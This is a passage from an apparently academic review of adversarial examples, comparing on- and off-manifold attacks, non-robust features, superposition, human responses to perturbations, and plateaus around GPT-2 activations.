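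*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) reports that methods for reducing the dimension don't give the robustness that would be expected if extra dimensions were the whole problem. It treats directions in which the data vary a lot as on-manifold and those in which they vary little as off-manifold. A later version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, proposes that some low-variance directions carry information needed to separate the classes, and that ordinary training learns them too slowly. If so, a change that is off-manifold by this definition can affect the correct label, so it can't be dismissed as irrelevant just because it leaves the data manifold.

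### Attacks through a generator

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) concluded the opposite, that attacks along the manifold succeed more often. They estimated the manifold with generative models, networks that turn a latent vector and a label into an image. Their attack finds the latent vector for a photograph, changes it within a fixed limit, and generates a new image with the same label. The table compares a classifier's accuracy under this attack and under an ordinary pixel attack.

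| | Standard training, pixel attack | Standard training, latent attack | Adversarial training, pixel attack | Adversarial training, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

After standard training, the latent attack did more damage than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. It did far more damage after adversarial training, but that training had used only pixel attacks. Training on latent attacks didn't protect against pixel attacks either, with accuracy at 3.21% or below on all three datasets. The two attacks therefore probably exploit different weaknesses, as the results on the artificial tasks also suggested.

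The latent attack doesn't limit how much pixel values may change, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the image can change a lot. They rely on the generator to preserve the correct label. If it sometimes produces an ambiguous image when given the label "cat", some of the counted errors aren't errors.

To compare changes of equal length, they also approximated the manifold by principal components, the directions in which the training images of a class vary most. On CIFAR-10, a standard network kept 12% accuracy when an attack could use the 500 directions of greatest variance, and 22% when it could use the 500 of least variance. This fairer test favours the on-manifold attack, but a flat subspace of 500 dimensions is a very loose estimate of the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues put the dimension of a class of natural images at about 10, although this number also depends on the method.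 Mind the Manifold's blog review *paper review solving adversarial* reports easily getting about 250 from the same estimators. It also notes that one of them counts an image of a cat surrounded by strong noise as high-dimensional, even though people still see the cat.

The corresponding figures for the adversarially trained network are hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% for attacks restricted to 1,000 directions, but 73.22% for an unrestricted attack. With the same limit on perturbation length, the unrestricted attack should lower accuracy at least as much as the restricted ones.

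### How the choice of ruler changes the ranking

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Shamir and colleagues measured how far an image had to move in pixel space before its label changed, whereas Xiao and colleagues fixed a distance in latent space and counted errors. In the simplest generative model, which is based on principal components, a latent step of length 1 moves the image by about one standard deviation of the data, so the step is longer in directions where images vary more.

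Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a network's score changes by 1 per unit of pixel distance in a direction where the data have a standard deviation of 10, and by 20 per unit in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1. Measured in pixel distance, the score is 20 times as sensitive to the second direction. Measured in standard deviations, the same network's score is five times as sensitive to the first, because a change of one standard deviation moves the score by 10 in the first direction and by only 2 in the second.

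Xiao and colleagues' own theory gives a similar result. They analysed data that follow a bell curve in every direction, with a loss that measures how improbable a point is. Moving a point from the mean by a distance δ in a direction with variance λ raises this loss by δ²/(2λ). A move of a given length therefore raises the loss most in directions of low variance, which is the opposite of what they found on CIFAR-10 with a standard network. The theory may not apply to image classifiers because their loss depends on the label scores rather than on how improbable the image is.

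### Estimates from diffusion models

Many newer attacks produce more natural images by using diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes the usual method, which is similar to Xiao and colleagues' latent attack but uses a diffusion model as the generator.

These models can also supply the directions of the manifold. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) uses the correction that a diffusion model applies to a noisy image. This correction changes little when the image moves along the manifold and a lot when it moves away, so its rate of change distinguishes the two kinds of direction. But the correction is usually unreliable off the manifold when the image contains no noise, which is the case that matters for adversarial examples. *GeoEdit* (2026) instead makes many small changes to a latent vector,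 generates the images and finds the principal components of the results. The paper provides error bounds, but the directions come from the set of images the model generates, which may differ from the set of natural photographs.

Other methods are much cruder. The decoder in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) restricts the attack to smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, so any fine-grained change counts as off-manifold, even if real photographs contain such detail. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) treats resizing an image or rounding its brightness values to fewer levels as an approximate return to the manifold.

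*NatADiff* (2025) reports that its diffusion-generated adversarial images cluster between the true class and the target class. This resembles Squiggles, where errors on the manifold mostly lay near the true boundary. However, the clusters are not independent evidence about where the meaning changes, because the method is designed to steer images towards the place where the classes meet, and the clusters appear in the activations of the classifier under attack.

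When a detector of AI-generated images is tested on a generator's output, the generator's manifold is the right one by definition. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) describes attacks on such a detector that change only the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Every image the model produces is AI-generated, so the correct label can't change, and a successful attack is a real error on that manifold. Training on these images raised the detector's average score from 79.19 to 94.63, much more than training on pixel attacks did. This fits the view of Stutz and colleagues that errors on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors. But the detector labels an image's origin, so the result may not apply to classifiers that label what a photograph shows.

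### When the estimate is further away than the boundary

An estimate of the manifold can show whether an adversarial example lies on it only if the estimate's error is small compared with the adversarial change. Shamir and colleagues report that the average distance between the originals and the images rebuilt by their autoencoders was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is about 260 times the length of the unrestricted adversarial change. They also report mean squared errors that, if taken per pixel value, would imply distances of only about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9. Even with these smaller figures, the estimated manifold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is further from a typical photograph than the decision boundary.

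The estimated manifold's directions could still be roughly right, since one surface can run parallel to another at some distance. If they are, the ImageNet result counts against the natural-input claim. The on-manifold change of 0.849, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, would alter each by about half a brightness step. Shamir and colleagues agree that this is too small to see, so the label changed along the estimated manifold while the meaning stayed the same. A defender of the claim can answer that a more accurate estimate would exclude those directions, and these experiments do not rule that out. Koulakis and Seibold, in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, describe the geometry of real datasets as "only coarsely estimable".

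Removing the estimated manifold's directions lengthened the attack by at most 4% on all three datasets, so it is much safer to conclude that a network's label can change very close to a photograph in directions outside any of these estimated manifolds. Whether photographs also have false transitions along their true manifold remains open. A more convincing test would use an estimate whose error is well below the length of the attack, and compare the result with those for random subspaces of the same dimension.

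## Whether the perturbations carry meaning

The argument from adversarial examples depends on the correct label staying the same while the output jumps. People who look at the altered photographs agree that the label hasn't changed. But a change too faint to notice could still contain patterns that distinguish real dogs from real cats. In that case the network would be responding to evidence about the label.

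### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that ordinary adversarial perturbations do contain such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst small change to every image. A useful feature that isn't robust helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can easily reverse it.

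An invented example shows why training would favour such a feature. Suppose a visible quantity averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a faint quantity averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A classifier that uses only the visible quantity gets 2.3% of images wrong, and one that uses only the faint quantity gets about 3 in ten million wrong. The best linear rule gives the visible quantity a weight of 4 and the faint one a weight of 250. Changing the faint quantity by 0.12 then flips the classification of a typical image, whereas the visible quantity would have to change by 1 to flip the judgement of people who rely on it.

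The definition alone can't show that real perturbations work like this. In the toy network with 10,000 extra inputs, the sum g also counts as useful and non-robust, even though the extra inputs contain no information about the label. It counts as useful because it matches the visible input s on all natural data. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that every robust feature has a non-robust partner of this kind, so every dataset has features that meet the definition.

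Ilyas and colleagues ran a more informative experiment. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked another class as the target, and made a change of length 0.5 or less that caused a standard network to classify the image as the target. They then relabelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

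With random targets, the new network got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the target was always the next class in a fixed order, so every cat had the label "deer". A network that relied on the visible content would call ordinary cats deer and get nearly everything wrong, but the new network still got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

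The two invented cases would give nearly opposite next-class results. In the toy network, the extra inputs are zero in every natural image, so a retrained network could use only the visible input and would get every test image wrong. In the example with the faint quantity, suppose the attack moves that quantity by 0.2, to its usual value for the other class. The retrained network would then learn a weight of −4 for the visible quantity, which has the wrong sign, and 250 for the faint one, yet it would get only about 5 in 100,000 ordinary images wrong. The real result lies between these extremes, which is strong evidence that the perturbations include patterns found in real images of the target class.

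### Other ways the new network could have learned

The random-target result is weaker evidence than the next-class result, because an attack may also slightly strengthen visible features of the target class. When targets are random, the image's original features don't favor any other label, so a classifier could learn from that slight change. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only ten robust features. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% after training on random targets but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on next-class targets.

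Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace describes this as distillation, in which one network's knowledge passes to another through its labels, and he sees the result of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case.

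The perturbations still carry meaning under that explanation. In the next-class experiment, the label depends only on the original class, so it contains no information about the first network. The new network must have learned about the target class from the altered pixels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had proposed exactly this transfer of useful features between networks. Their reply seems right, since the test measures accuracy on ordinary photographs, not agreement with the first network.

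### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples don't contain these patterns. He searched for changes that made one network predict the target class while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still predicted the correct one. Almost none of these changes fooled a newly trained network. He then repeated the next-class experiment with these changes. The table shows how often the attacks made a new network predict the target class, and how the retrained network labelled ordinary test images.

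| Attack | Fools a new network | Correct label after retraining | Next class after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, each pixel limited to 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary, length limited to 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, each pixel limited to 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Non-transferring, length limited to 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing about the target class from the non-transferring changes, so it relied on the visible content, as the toy network would. Yet these changes fooled the original network more than 98% of the time. Nakkiran calls them "bugs", meaning flaws of one particular network. Even with ordinary attacks, visible content sometimes had the stronger influence, as in the top row. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist and claim only that useful non-robust features cause part of adversarial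 vulnerability.

Nakkiran also built a task with no faint patterns to learn. Every image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A neural network was also robust after a single pass through the data. Once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its label for almost every test image. These flips come from the network bending its boundary around mislabelled images. They can't reflect hidden evidence about the correct label, because the data contain none.

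To estimate how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of each network from different starting weights. They measured how much an attack on the original network also changed the copies' average output, relative to the usual difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 indicates a bug, and a score of 1 means the copies distinguish the altered image from the original as strongly as they distinguish ordinary images of the two classes.

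For a standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel could change by at most 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at the usual limit of 8/255. Many of the label flips closest to the original photograph are therefore probably bugs, while stronger attacks mostly use patterns that other networks also respond to. The score is based on the assumption that copies agree because they have found real patterns in the data, but copies trained in the same way could also share a flaw.

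The network's response to nearby images may help to tell the two kinds of altered image apart. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around several images and found a sharp, narrow minimum around the bugs. Around altered images that used shared patterns, the loss was about as flat as around natural images. They separately tested the small random shifts, rotations, flips and colour changes used in training. About 86% of examples designed not to transfer returned to the correct label, while 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. The breadth of the region beyond a transition may therefore be a better sign than steepness of whether the transition is meaningful. However, the loss plots show only a few examples, and even the broad regions contain images that people would label differently from the network.

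Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the shared patterns should count as meaning. They built one dataset from the patterns a standard network uses (non-robust) and another from those an adversarially trained network uses (robust). They trained networks on each dataset with labels and by three methods that don't use labels: matching different views of an image, removing noise, and filling in hidden parts. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could recognise ordinary images from what each network had learned, and divided this by the accuracy reached with natural training images. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust patterns scored 0.645 after training with labels, but only 0.074 after matching views and 0.141 after removing noise. The robust patterns scored at least 0.775 with the same three methods.

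Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That may be too strong, because the visible content of the non-robust images is unrelated to their labels, and there is little reason to expect a method that never uses the labels to pick out the faint pattern over everything else. The result does show that these patterns are a much narrower kind of evidence than a cat's ears or tail, which remain useful however one trains the network.

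### Interference between overlapping features

A rival explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Because the features' directions overlap, an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, in a combination that natural images never produce, so that their small effects on the target add up.

If plateaus come from the suppression of weak features, that suppression would also explain why plateaus have weak points. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks can suppress interference with negative biases, which a unit's input has to outweigh before the unit becomes active, but that this fails when an attacker coordinates the interference.

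If a single layer spreads 100 features of equal strength as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps between one feature and all 100 (including itself) add up to 100/20 = 5. Before any suppression, the worst change of a given length can then alter that feature's apparent strength √5 (about 2.2) times as much as it could without overlap. This factor is modest, but Gorton and Lewis argue that an attacker can exploit it again at each layer.

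Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Such networks pack in more features when each is rarely active, which increases superposition. Across 30 networks trained at different levels of sparsity, small attacks generally did more damage where there was more superposition, though vulnerability dipped when the network arranged features in opposite pairs. Training networks against attacks also reduced superposition. In this toy setting, changing either superposition or robustness therefore changed the other, although robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict.

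The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because researchers cannot yet control how much superposition it has. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks trained against attacks of different strengths. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a network's activations from a few features at a time, and took its reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition. The error was lower in the more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other explanation, but on the account of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training might make a network drop its non-robust features. The autoencoder would then have fewer features to reconstruct, whether or not overlap caused the vulnerability.

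Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task where every possible input has a known correct label. Each class has its own group of numbers, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network passes the input through a layer with m dimensions before choosing among k classes. After every attack, they recalculated the correct class and counted the attack as a success only if that class hadn't changed.

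With as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks at each tested strength produced no adversarial examples. Whenever an attack changed the network's label, it also changed the correct label. With fewer dimensions than classes, adversarial examples appeared, and robustness fell as the number of classes per dimension rose. The attack directions closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and random directions score about 0. This is good causal evidence that superposition can create false transitions.

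The theory also offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When features in the training data were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations led every network to nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Superposition could therefore produce both weaknesses that networks share and the ones specific to a single network that Nakkiran found. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it also explains the retraining result, because a perturbation combines many individually useful features. The two accounts are therefore hard to tell apart by retraining alone.

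Stevinson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in transformers that classify images. They placed a narrow layer before the final scores and recorded how an attack, such as one from "truck" to "car", changed the scores of other classes, such as "horse" and "ship". In CIFAR-10 networks, these side effects correlated with the overlaps between class directions at 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and at 0.16 when it had ten.

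This experiment shows less about causes than the artificial task does. With only two dimensions, all ten scores depend on the same two numbers, so the side effects have to follow the overlaps fairly closely regardless of what made the network vulnerable. Attacks also succeeded with ten dimensions, where the class directions overlapped little, so superposition at that layer is not necessary for adversarial examples. Earlier layers may have a lot of it, though. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient.

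### How people respond to the same perturbations

If perturbations contain real patterns, people might respond to them too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) blurred images roughly as the human eye does and designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once. Their 38 participants saw each image for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Each pixel changed by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, which was noticeable but did not change what the picture showed to someone with time to look. For comparison, participants also saw images with the same perturbation turned upside down.

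The perturbations influenced people's choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of this design with 38 participants. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for the adversarial images than for the upside-down controls (95% confidence interval), with a moderate standardised effect size of 0.66. Part of the difference may have arisen because the perturbations hid useful parts of the image. Without a time limit, people still confused cats and dogs more often, 13.5% compared with 8.9%.

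Three larger experiments avoided this problem. In each, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, a photograph of neither a cat nor a truck might be altered towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other. The largest change to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps. People chose the version that the networks scored higher for that class at rates 5 to 7 percentage points above chance in two of the experiments, and 3 to 5 points above in the third. The bias grew with the size of the change and appeared for every class tested.

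So the perturbations are not just noise to people, but their effect on people is tiny compared with their effect on networks. People can pick one of two pictures as more cat-like about 55% of the time without either picture looking like a cat. The results don't change the correct label, but they make it harder to claim that the perturbations have no meaningful content. They also probably don't extend to perturbations that exploit bugs in only one network, since perturbations that fool many networks are the most likely to contain shared patterns.

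Studies with more obvious alterations disagree about how similarly people and networks interpret images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the labels networks give to such images, including ones that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues, and reports that it fell almost to chance under tighter controls. Even when people can predict a network's label, they may not think it is correct.

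### When later layers represent another image

A defender of the inference can answer that the transition marks a semantic boundary between the model's own categories, even if people see the same cat, because the later layers represent the new class once the label has changed.

For an ordinary attack, a change in the last hidden layer adds little support for this reply. A classifier computes its label directly from that layer, so the label can't flip unless the layer changes. A hidden vector that matches another image's vector more closely than the label requires would be better evidence.

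Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) provided this in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They altered a photograph imperceptibly so that its activations at a chosen hidden layer closely resembled those of a quite different photograph. Ilyas and colleagues used a similar method to build a training set. They started from one image x₀ and changed it to minimise

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖

where x′ is the altered image, x is another training image, and g gives the activations in the last hidden layer. With a standard network, the result still looked mostly like x₀. When Crawford and colleagues trained a new network on such images with the labels of the images they imitated, it reached 81.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.1% after normal training. The imitation evidently reproduced much of what the network uses to recognise a class.

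This gives the defender some of the independent evidence needed to support a claim about the model's own categories. It also makes it harder to use those categories to find out what an input means. Suppose A and B are the activations caused by pictures of a cat and a truck, and the output has a sharp transition on the line between them. A nearly invisible change to the cat picture can move the activations from A almost to B, so the output goes through essentially the same transition even though the picture still shows a cat.

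The imitation also extends the argument from labels to internal vectors. If two photographs are 15 apart in pixel space (an invented figure) and changing the first by 0.5 makes its activations imitate the second's, the activations move about as far as they would between the two photographs, but over a thirtieth of the pixel distance. Their average slope is then about 30 times steeper on the path where the meaning stays the same. But the endpoints alone don't show whether the activations change steadily or stay on a plateau and then jump.

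After a strong attack, an image may produce the same output as an ordinary image of its new class while the activations behind that output are quite unusual. Gorton and Lewis used an autoencoder to count active features in the final stage of a ResNet-18. The average was 126 for clean images, 128 after a one-step attack, and 351 after a strong attack that optimised only the label.

Another drawback of explaining a network by its own categories is that people may not find the explanation meaningful. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, an explanation can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

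### Training that brings the two boundaries closer together

Adversarial training changes what the perturbations look like. When Ilyas et al. and Crawford et al. repeated the imitation method with an adversarially trained network, the altered images came to resemble the images they imitated. For example, a picture had to start looking like a truck to match a truck's activations. Ordinary attacks on such networks tend to have a similar effect, as with the altered image of a ship that could pass for a car.

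The example with the visible and faint quantities suggests why. For two classes that follow bell curves, Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against attacks makes the classifier behave as if the data varied more evenly in all directions. As a simplification, suppose this training has the effect of adding 0.25 to both variances. The weight on the visible quantity then falls from 4 to 2, and the weight on the faint one falls from 250 to 0.4. The most damaging direction moves from 89 degrees away from the visible axis to 11 degrees. A typical image now flips after a change of 1.0 instead of 0.12, which is about where people would change the label. But the error rate on ordinary images rises from about 4 in 100 million to 2.1%, because the classifier now makes little use of the faint quantity.

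Real networks show a similar shift. Adversarial training moved the decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 network further away. The average length of change that Crawford and colleagues needed to alter features shared across copies of the network also rose from 0.38 to 1.61. At the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate under attack, compared with 0.7% for the standard network. Bugs became rarer under weak attacks, but 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 still scored below 0.1, so not all the remaining transitions follow visible changes.

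The improvement depends on the training method as well as the images. Crawford and colleagues used standard training to train a new network on the images made to resemble others inside an adversarially trained network. The new network kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for a network trained normally on ordinary images. Under attacks of 8/255, its accuracy was only 2.0%. With standard training, the network had apparently learned fragile features again, even from images designed to contain robust ones.

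Training for robustness can also make a network ignore changes that alter the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found small changes to handwritten digits that led people to give them a new label but didn't change the answers of robust classifiers. Some of these classifiers had a mathematical guarantee that the output would stay the same within a given distance of the original image.

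This error arises because the same distance limit applies to every kind of change. In a 28 × 28 image of a digit, with brightness from 0 to 1, noise of 0.15 on every pixel has a length of 28 × 0.15 = 4.2 and leaves the digit easy to read. Suppose that erasing ten white pixels, a change of length √10, or about 3.2, turns the digit into a different one. A network that ignores the noise by keeping its answer the same for all changes up to 4.2 must also ignore the erased pixels. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much further apart than the usual attack limit, so that limit probably doesn't force this error, but a larger one could.

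A standard network's output can therefore change sharply where the meaning stays the same. An overly robust network's output can also stay flat across a semantic boundary, so a search for output jumps would miss that boundary.

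## Where plateaus hold around GPT-2 activations

For a language model, the reply from the data manifold contains two claims that need separate evidence. The claim about location is that plateaus surround the activations that real text produces, but not arbitrary points in activation space. The claim about direction is that each plateau extends only along the data manifold, so a change that leads off the manifold also leads off the plateau. Setting adversarial examples aside requires the claim about direction. If the output also stays nearly constant over large off-manifold changes, nobody can dismiss a jump in one off-manifold direction on the grounds that there was no reason to expect a plateau there.

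Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small, an older language model with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

### Natural and random starting points

Heimersheim and Mendel gave GPT-2 small ten-token passages of web text and changed the residual stream at the last token, just before the second layer. They started from either natural activations or random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones. (Covariance measures how much each number in the vector varies and how strongly each pair varies together.) From each starting point, they moved towards other random vectors and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

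Their measure was the KL divergence. If P gives the original probabilities and Q the probabilities after the change,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln(P(t)/Q(t))

where the sum runs over every possible next token t. It is zero if P and Q are identical, and it becomes large if Q gives very little probability to tokens that were likely under P.

The experiments used two kinds of path. A straight path adds more and more of a fixed direction, until the added vector is as long as the original activation. A constant-length path rotates the activation from 0 to 180 degrees, where it points the opposite way. This controls for the possibility that the network reacts only to unusual vector length.

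On the constant-length paths, the KL divergence barely changed until the activation had turned about 40 degrees from a natural starting point. From random starting points it rose immediately.

A 40-degree rotation is large, moving a vector of length r by 2r · sin(20°), or 0.68r. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical length of 56 for activations at this layer, so the rotation moves them by about 38. For comparison, Heimersheim and Mendel put the typical distance between two natural activations at about 50.

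This supports the claim about location fairly directly, but Heimersheim and Mendel warned that the result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike its usual ones.

### How much of the flatness comes from the measure

A KL curve can start flat even if nothing inside the network resists the change. Giglemiani and colleagues got a step-shaped KL curve by steadily changing the final vector just before the model converts it into scores, where no later layer could have created a plateau.

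If a model has only two possible next tokens and their scores differ by 4, their probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018. If the difference then falls steadily from 4 to −4, the KL divergence is 0.07 after a quarter of the path, 0.60 halfway and 3.86 at the end. The first quarter contributes only 2% of the total, although the scores change at the same rate throughout.

The contrast between natural and random starting points is better evidence than the flatness itself, because both curves use the same measure. But a confident prediction gives a flatter KL curve than an uncertain one, so the contrast might arise because GPT-2 is more confident on natural activations. Heimersheim reported a check that makes this explanation unlikely. The difference between the natural and random cases disappeared when the researchers changed the activation at the twelfth layer instead of the second, so the layers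 in between must produce it.

Giglemiani and colleagues mostly used the straight-line distance between the last layer's vectors with and without the change. This distance grows steadily from the start and then rises sharply, so the "plateau" is not flat on this measure. When they moved from one natural activation towards another, the slope stayed within 10% of its initial value for an average distance of 12, and was steepest at about 21. Whether GPT-2 has plateaus in the strict sense therefore depends on the measure, but it does have long stretches of slow change around natural activations.

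### What counts as a random direction

The width of a plateau also depends on how researchers draw random directions. Heimersheim and Mendel found that directions drawn uniformly at random changed the output much less than directions based on the covariance of natural activations.

Natural activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the later layers probably respond mostly to the high-variance directions. Suppose that activations have a standard deviation of 10 in 8 of the 768 directions and of 1 in the other 760, and that the output depends only on the 8. An unstructured change has about 1% of its squared length in those 8 directions, while a change with the same covariance as the activations has 51% there. At equal length, the matched change therefore moves the activation about seven times as far in the 8 directions. Unstructured noise would make plateaus look much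 wider than they are for changes that resemble natural variation. Heimersheim and Mendel used matched vectors for the comparison above, which makes the 40 degrees more impressive than the same angle would be with unstructured noise.

They also reported that moving from one natural activation towards another changed the output sooner than moving towards a matched random vector, which they took as a sign that the network is especially sensitive to the features it uses. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from A to B is B − A, so each step adds some of B and removes some of A. If A and B are equally long and at right angles, removing A accounts for half of the squared length of B − A. The output may therefore change early because the original activation is being removed, regardless of what replaces it.

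Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two other activations, so the direction no longer depended on A. They averaged over about 2 million tokens and changed the activations before the seventh layer. Natural and matched random directions now changed the output by nearly the same amount, though both still changed it more than unstructured directions did. Heimersheim then added a note to the 2024 report expressing less confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

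Subtracting A may not fully explain the gap between the two kinds of direction. The original comparison subtracted A to compute both kinds, and the subtraction makes no difference on a constant-length path, because a rotation uses only the part of the direction at right angles to A. Heimersheim and Mendel saw the same gap on those paths, though in only a few plotted examples. The correction does not affect the claim about location, because that comparison constructed directions the same way for both kinds of starting point.

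### Activations assembled from features

Random vectors differ from natural activations in many ways, so they are an easy comparison. Giglemiani and colleagues built harder ones with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds an activation x from a few features:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction and each f is a strength, nearly all of them zero. The directions are candidates for the features that the language model uses, and people can often say what one of them responds to. A typical activation in GPT-2 small used about 21, and the strongest made up about half of the total.

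Giglemiani and colleagues replaced every active feature of a natural activation with another feature that is active about equally often, at the same strength. In a more careful version, they also tried to preserve the angles between the strongest feature and the rest. They then moved each type of starting point towards random vectors 1,000 times and noted when the last layer's vector had shifted by 20.

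Plateaus were longest around natural activations. They were about as long around the careful imitations as around random vectors, and shorter around the simpler imitations. When the autoencoder rebuilt a natural activation from that activation's own features, the result still had a plateau, so the autoencoder's errors don't explain the imitations' shorter plateaus. The combination of features seems to matter. The rebuilt activation is itself artificial, so a plateau doesn't require the exact activation that a text produced.

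Heimersheim and Mendel predicted that a natural activation would keep its plateau after a researcher added or removed a few features. Giglemiani and colleagues replaced all the features, so their result doesn't refute this prediction, though it is some evidence against the idea that every set of meaningful features has its own plateau. A defender of the semantic reading can answer that a random set of features, like a sentence of unrelated words, means nothing as a whole.

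The imitations looked more convincing when Giglemiani and colleagues used them as endpoints. The researchers moved from natural activations towards each type and recorded where the last layer changed fastest.

| Moving towards | Average distance to the steepest point | Share of the path to the target at the steepest point |
|---|---|---|
| Another natural activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| A rebuilt natural activation | 20.7 | 53% |
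| A careful imitation | 21.7 | 56% |
| A simple imitation | 24.8 | 57% |
| A matched random vector | 26.2 | 65% |

The careful imitations seem much closer to natural activations in the middle column than in the last one, mainly because they are nearer to the starting points than the simple imitations are. All these directions also subtract the starting activation, so the table is open to Lee and Heimersheim's objection. The results for different starting points are more useful here.

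In experiments on newer models by Finlayson and colleagues, artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones also lay in a slow region, though unstructured random vectors of the same length did not. Natural activations usually grew in length as they passed through the layers, whereas the artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer for each model, this difference separated the two with a score of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing. The claim about location should therefore be weaker. Slow regions lie where natural activations are, but they can be large enough to include some vectors that no text would produce.

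### Directions with a known meaning

*Finding features in transformers*, a research update from March 2026, returned to sensitive directions with a better candidate for a feature, the contrastive direction. Like the concept directions described earlier, it is built from matched prompts. The researchers wrote thirty prompts for each of two classes, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin, and took the difference between the two average activations. They did this for English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female.

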